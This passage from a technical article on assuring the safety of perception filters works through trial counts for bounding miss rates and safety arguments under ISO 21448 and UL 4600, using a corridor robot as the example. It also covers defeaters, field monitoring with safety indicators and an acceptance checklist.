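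According to the paper's abstract, the readable rules increase safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability. For hazardous misses, the figures support only the claim about availability, because the rules removed none of the remaining hazard. Salvi and colleagues argue, correctly, that there was little left to remove in these conditions.

Safety gain plus residual hazard should also be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so the rows may not describe the same images. With about 2,300 images in the test, the whole comparison depends on roughly 9 to 13 hazardous misses.

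Missing a car in one image doesn't cause a crash by itself. By the paper's calculation, the tracking software loses a car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a collision. Counting runs of 14 misses would therefore measure danger better than counting single misses.

### How many trials are enough

If a filter misses a hazard with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A filter with a 1% miss rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of completing 300 trials without a miss, and a filter with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. No misses in 300 trials therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

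Every trial has to include the hazard. In 300 ordinary crossings, the corridor robot would meet only one or two people. At 100 crossings a day, it would take 600 days to meet 300 people, so the team has to stage the trials.

If the robot's two sensors together miss 1% of people, the chance that somebody is there after two empty reports is about 1 in 19,000 by Bayes' rule. That is below the team's 1 in 10,000 threshold for crossing, so 300 clean trials would be enough for this purpose.

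A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% is within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. Repeating the test until the filter passes would make the result meaningless. A team that wants to allow for one miss can instead plan 473 trials in advance, and a result of at most one miss would support the same 1% limit.

The calculation applies only to the conditions tested. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the trials must be a random sample of the conditions in actual use, and that each result must be judged correctly. Walking the same dummy past the robot 300 times in the same light is closer to one trial than to 300. If the robot also works at night, it needs another 300 trials in the dark to support the same limit there.

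Operation without incidents is much weaker evidence, because the robot meets no hazard most of the time. A robot with a dead camera has a 61% chance of making 100 crossings without anyone in its way. A robot with only the main detector, which doesn't meet the team's threshold, has a 47% chance of going 30 days without missing a person.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has about an even chance of running another *n* without one, if nothing else is known about it. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Engineers can examine a filter's rules this way, but they don't understand neural networks well enough to do the same for perception.

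### What the safety argument should say about unknowns

The test results should go into a written argument that also states what remains unknown. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system without faults reaches the limits of its design. A working camera blinded by low sun falls under this standard, while a broken camera falls under ISO 26262. A filter's safety argument needs to cover both kinds of failure, since either can lead to an empty report.

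ISO also counts gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, and notes that a gap can be known or unknown. Uber made no provision for jaywalkers, which fits this description.

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria they have set. They must then keep checking that estimate once the system is in use, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the likelihood of encountering such a scenario has to be "sufficiently small" and that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk.

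*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard for leaving exposure (how often a dangerous situation arises) out of its risk evaluation. Exposure matters for the corridor robot because its two sensors are good enough when people are present at 1 in 200 crossings, but not when they are present at 1 in 20. The standard's 2022 edition is still current, and ISO registered a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

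UL 4600 (latest edition March 2023) covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It calls for a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

Koopman's (2021) slides on automated vehicles divide the claim "system avoids pedestrians" into three smaller ones: the car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around the ones it has detected, and stops if it can't. A car that detects nobody could still satisfy the second claim, which covers only detected pedestrians, so the argument needs separate evidence about missed detections.

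In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose Assurance 2.0, a more sceptical way to write such arguments. It separates test results from the conclusions people want to draw from them. For the robot, the measured claim is "no misses in 300 staged trials", and the useful claim is "the robot misses fewer than 1% of people in this corridor". Whoever writes the argument has to justify the step from the first claim to the second by showing that the trials resemble real crossings.

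Authors also write down doubts about the argument, called defeaters, and must either refute each one or accept it as a residual risk. The robot's team might record these:

| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The trials included only people standing up | Another 300 trials with people crouching, no misses | Refuted for crouching |
| Both sensors could go blind together | A fixed marker exposes nine in ten shared failures | Remainder accepted as a residual risk |
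| There may be oil on the floor | No sensor measures it, but the robot is slow and spills are rare | Accepted by a named manager |
| A hazard may be missing from the list | The floor and range sensors catch some unnamed hazards, and staff report surprises | Accepted, with a review every three months |

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is that no credible new information should be able to change the conclusion. A claim that the list of hazards is complete could hardly meet that standard, since one unlisted hazard, such as a ladder, would disprove the claim. The team can defend a narrower claim about which hazards the filter measures and which it treats as absent.

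### Hazards nobody has thought of

Critics can object that no test includes hazards nobody has thought of. Even the secret object in the fifth test is something the reviewer thought of, and nobody can stage 300 trials of an unknown hazard.

The usual advice is to keep monitoring after release. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on vehicle safety, says that unknowns would remain even with a perfect design, and recommends tracking how often real surprises occur, including near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm.

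UL 4600 makes such monitoring part of the safety case by requiring safety performance indicators, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. These indicators measure whether the claims in the case still hold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of counting pedestrians that one type of sensor failed to detect, which can expose a problem before any collisions happen. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking whether a car keeps a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

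For the corridor robot, the team could review every crossing where only the second sensor reported a person. At 100 crossings a day, this would produce about two reports a day, nearly all false alarms. About once every 44 days, the team would find a real person whom the main detector had missed. With 20 robots, it would find one every two or three days and could notice if the rate rose after a software update.

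Monitoring doesn't fully answer the objection. Comparing the sensors can't expose a hazard that neither one registers, such as oil, although wheel slip might reveal it. Somebody may also have to encounter the hazard before anyone learns of it. Bloomfield and Rushby would limit early use to what the existing evidence supports and extend it as experience accumulates, but they concede that early users face a greater risk. The robot's team could start by running one robot at walking pace in a quiet corridor, which would reduce the harm from an unknown hazard and give staff time to find it.

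### Acceptance checklist

- The log shows which checks ran for every decision and when the sensors took each measurement.
- Deleting inputs never turns a refusal into a permission, except where a named person has accepted the default.
- A blind, frozen or late sensor ends the permission within a stated time and distance.
- Killing the check stops the action, and restarting it does not restore the permission without new evidence.
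- Unlabelled objects and actions chosen by the reviewer trigger the planned fallback.
- The filter does not treat an area as empty if a hidden hazard there would produce the same inputs.
- The miss rate comes from trials with the hazard present, counted separately for each condition.
- The test report gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost together, and states what the scores count.
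- The safety argument lists every accepted unknown, the reason for accepting it and the field reports that would reopen the decision.
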